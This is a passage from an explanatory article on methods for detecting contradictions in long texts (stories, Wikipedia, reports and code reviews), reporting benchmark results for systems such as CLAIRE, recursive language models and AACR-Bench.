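Length may not explain the whole difference, because the longer stories came from another collection. Within the main test, all 14 models did worse on longer stories, but the correlations were weak, between −0.03 and −0.20. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

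In the last two rows, a small entailment model compared every ordered pair of sentences and flagged the story if any pair seemed to conflict. A story with 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs. If the model wrongly flags 0.2% of pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it flags 96% of stories this long that have no contradictions.

Many of these false alarms probably occur because two sentences look contradictory without a third that reconciles them. In one of the fairy tales, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. If a model compared only the first and last events, the dragon would seem to chase the prince while asleep. When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarized this story, it left out the waking, which created a real plot hole.

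The verifier in the table is a second call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that checks each proposed plot hole and triggers another attempt if it rejects one. It cut false alarms by about half at both lengths, with a much smaller loss of located errors. OSVerify divides the work similarly for proofs. More reasoning helped much less than adding the verifier, and o1 did no better at high reasoning effort than at low. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the number of possible contradictions grows at least with the square of the number of sentences, so a model can't reason through them all in a long story.

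Nine English students who read a sample of the short stories had a recall of 64% and a precision of 84%. They mostly erred by overlooking details, whereas the models often mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction or magic for a logical error.

A contradiction can also be deliberate. The checker in *Lost in Stories* (2026), a benchmark of long stories written by models, can't distinguish a surprise ending from a mistake. A business report that gives two sales forecasts under different assumptions can raise the same problem.

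### Searching Wikipedia for conflicts

Wikipedia has too many claims to compare every pair. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that starts from one claim and searches for the passages most likely to conflict with it. CLAIRE finds passages with a similar meaning, has a model rank them, and reads the top 15. It can then search again based on what it has found, check whether two people with the same name are different, or get an explanation of a technical term. Finally, it scores how likely the claim is to be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia.

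With 20 passages per claim, a system like this would examine 20,000 combinations instead of 499,500 for a text with 1,000 claims. It can also judge the retrieved passages together. In one case, an article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. According to a second passage, the sentence is on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates the seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Semnani and colleagues note that neither the second passage nor the third reveals the conflict by itself.

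CLAIRE checked 700 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia and flagged 44 as contradicting something else there. People confirmed 23 of these, so about half of the flags were false alarms. This suggests that at least 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia contradict another part of it. CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts, so the sample doesn't show what share of contradictions it catches.

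To measure recall, the researchers built a test set of 478 facts, including 196 that people had found to be inconsistent. The table compares CLAIRE with two simpler methods that search once and fetch 20 passages. All three used GPT-4o, and the percentages are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Method | Inconsistent facts flagged | Consistent facts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 86% | 42% |
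| One search, passages judged together | 87% | 43% |
| One search, passages judged one at a time | 95% | 52% |

The false-alarm rates are much higher than in the random sample because the researchers filled the test set with suspicious facts. False alarms often came from rounding, people who shared a name, and statements about different periods. CLAIRE also sometimes treated two people's opposing beliefs as a contradiction.

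Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. On average, they found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. But the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so an editor working on ordinary articles would probably find fewer and spend more of the time on false alarms.

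### Conflicts that similarity search misses

Similarity search works well when two passages give different values for the same thing, such as two birth dates for one person. It works less well when passages conflict only in what they imply. The sentence about mild weather and the recommendation for northern Norway are both about heat pumps, but so is nearly everything else in the report. A search based on the recommendation might return twenty other passages about Norway or the same pump instead of the sentence about mild weather.

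Sometimes a third passage connects the two that contradict each other, as it did for the birthplace of Acme's founder. For example, the report might recommend the pump for the town of Alta on page 38, give the town's winter temperatures on page 20, and state on page 12 that the pump stops working at −15°C. After a search for Alta, finding page 12 would take a second search, about low temperatures.

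CLAIRE can make that second search, but the test set is poorly suited to measuring the benefit. The researchers began with 89,300 facts and kept only the 1,880 for which a simple search found a conflicting passage. This removed most facts whose only contradictions were hard to find. The 86% recall therefore measures how well CLAIRE recognizes conflicts that a simple search can find, and its recall on all contradictions could be much lower.

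The kinds of contradiction in the data are consistent with this concern. More than half were conflicting numbers, and only 2.7% were logical contradictions that required an inference. Logical contradictions may be rare in Wikipedia, or the search may have missed them.

### Having a model write the comparison

A model can also write code to choose which passages to compare. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input as a variable in a Python session instead of in the model's context window. At first, the model sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that reads or searches parts of the input and can call a model on each part, as often as necessary. The session keeps the results in other variables, and the model sees only the beginning of any printed output. The model repeats these steps until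 it has an answer.

For the heat pump report, the code might have a model list every number on each page, group the numbers by what they measure, and then have a model check each group that contains different values. This would find two values for the same growth rate, however many pages separate them, without comparing growth rates with test temperatures.

The most relevant of the researchers' tests is OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 questions on a list of about 32,000 tokens. Each question requires information about nearly every pair of entries. These are the results with GPT-5, whose code called the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

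| Method | F1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input in one call | 0.1% | \$0.16 |
| Code that can't call a model | 43.9% | \$0.69 |
| Code that calls a model | 58.0% | \$0.33 |
| Two levels of recursion | 65.5% | \$0.33 |
| Three levels of recursion | 76.0% | \$0.39 |

With more than one level, the model that the code calls can write its own code and make further calls.

The gain is very large, but the main tasks don't test whether a model can find unknown errors, because the questions specify what to look for. The work also seems easier to divide than a search for contradictions. A model can label each entry separately, and ordinary code can then form the pairs and check the condition exactly. To find the conflict about northern Norway this way, the model would first have to realize that test temperatures and recommended locations should be compared.

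GPT-5 may also have scored so low on its own because the answers are long lists, and models tend to stop early when writing them. The code can avoid this by building the list piece by piece.

The method is less reliable with other models. Qwen3-Coder scored only 23.1% with one level of recursion, and more levels didn't help. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and so did its recursive calls. Costs were also unpredictable. The median run with GPT-5 cost less than a single call with the whole input, but a few runs in which the model struggled were so expensive that the average run cost more.

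In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried the method with two other models, though not on the task with pairs. On OOLONG, where the model has to count or compare labels across a list, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without the method, 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level. The 0% is misleading because, in a run that Wang inspected, the model had found the answers but hadn't used the required format. Each result comes from a single run on 20 questions.

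Recursion also slowed down simple searches. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find a phrase when it had the whole text, 89 seconds with one level of recursion, and 345 seconds with two. When asked about "magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data.

### Defects that span several code files

Suppose a programmer changes a function so that it returns prices without tax. The new code works, but an invoice page in another file still treats the prices as including tax. A reviewer who sees only the change can't confirm the error.

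*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the rest of the code helps a reviewer. It contains 200 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and a list of 1,505 problems in them. Software engineers checked each problem and marked how much context a reviewer needs to find it. Finding 233 of the problems requires information from outside the changed file, such as other files or the description of the pull request.

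Each model reviewed the changes in four ways. In the first three, it received the change alone, with three code snippets chosen by matching words, or with three chosen by similar meaning. In the fourth, it worked as an agent in Claude Code and could explore the files itself. The table shows each model's recall on the 233 problems.

| Model | Change alone | Snippets by words | Snippets by meaning | Agent |
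|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 38.6% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.9% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 8.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.0% | 19.3% | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 17.6% | 19.3% | 18.5% | 5.9% |

The snippets made little difference. The largest gain was 2.2 points, or five problems, and several models did slightly worse with them. Three snippets may not have included the file that mattered. The test doesn't show what would happen if the reviewer always received the right file.

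Surprisingly, models found up to 43% of these problems from the change alone, probably in part because every reviewer also received the pull request's title and description, which is all the extra context some of the problems require. A reviewer can also guess that other files may depend on a changed function. The list itself probably favours problems that the tested models tend to find, because 1,114 of the 1,505 problems came from comments written by AI systems that together used all five tested models.

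The agents' low recall doesn't show that exploring the code is harmful. As an agent, Claude wrote only about a twentieth as many comments, but 40% of them matched known problems, compared with 9% when it saw only the change. The agents also missed most of the problems visible in the change itself. Their exact scores are uncertain because the paper reports Claude's overall recall as 10.1%, which is lower than its recall in any of the three categories that make up the total.

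In another test, reported in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), all eight models did worse when they received more context. But even the largest context was only about 2,500 tokens, so it could include little code from other files.

A system can also give each changed file its own reviewer and let the reviewer look up other code. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes agents that can trace where the program uses a changed function and read the changes to other files. Each agent may comment only on the changes in its own file. In the example with prices, the agent reviewing the function could find the invoice page and warn about the change. It would have to look for code that uses the function, because nothing in the new code looks wrong.

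### Which passages end up in the same check

The methods differ in which combinations they examine, and a reviewer can still overlook a conflict when both passages are in front of it.

| Method | Combinations it examines | Combinations it never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one call | Potentially all of them, but the model chooses which to compare | None |
| Every pair of sentences | All pairs | Three or more sentences together |
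| *LegalWiz* | Pairs that pass the first filter | Pairs that the filter drops |
| CLAIRE | One claim with the passages it retrieves | The claim with any passage the searches miss |
| Recursive language model | Whatever its code selects | Whatever its code leaves out |
| Code review with three snippets | The change with those snippets | The change with the rest of the program |
| *OpenCodeReview* | One changed file with the code its agent looks up | The file with code the agent doesn't look up |

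A conflict can also involve far more than three passages. Suppose the heat pump report gives sales for ten regions on ten different pages, and the total on page 38 doesn't match their sum. No two of these figures contradict each other, so comparing pairs of claims would miss the error, and a text with 1,000 claims has more than $10^{25}$ possible sets of eleven, which is too many to check. But a program can collect the regional figures in one pass through the report, add them up and compare the result with the total, as long as someone has thought to check the sum.
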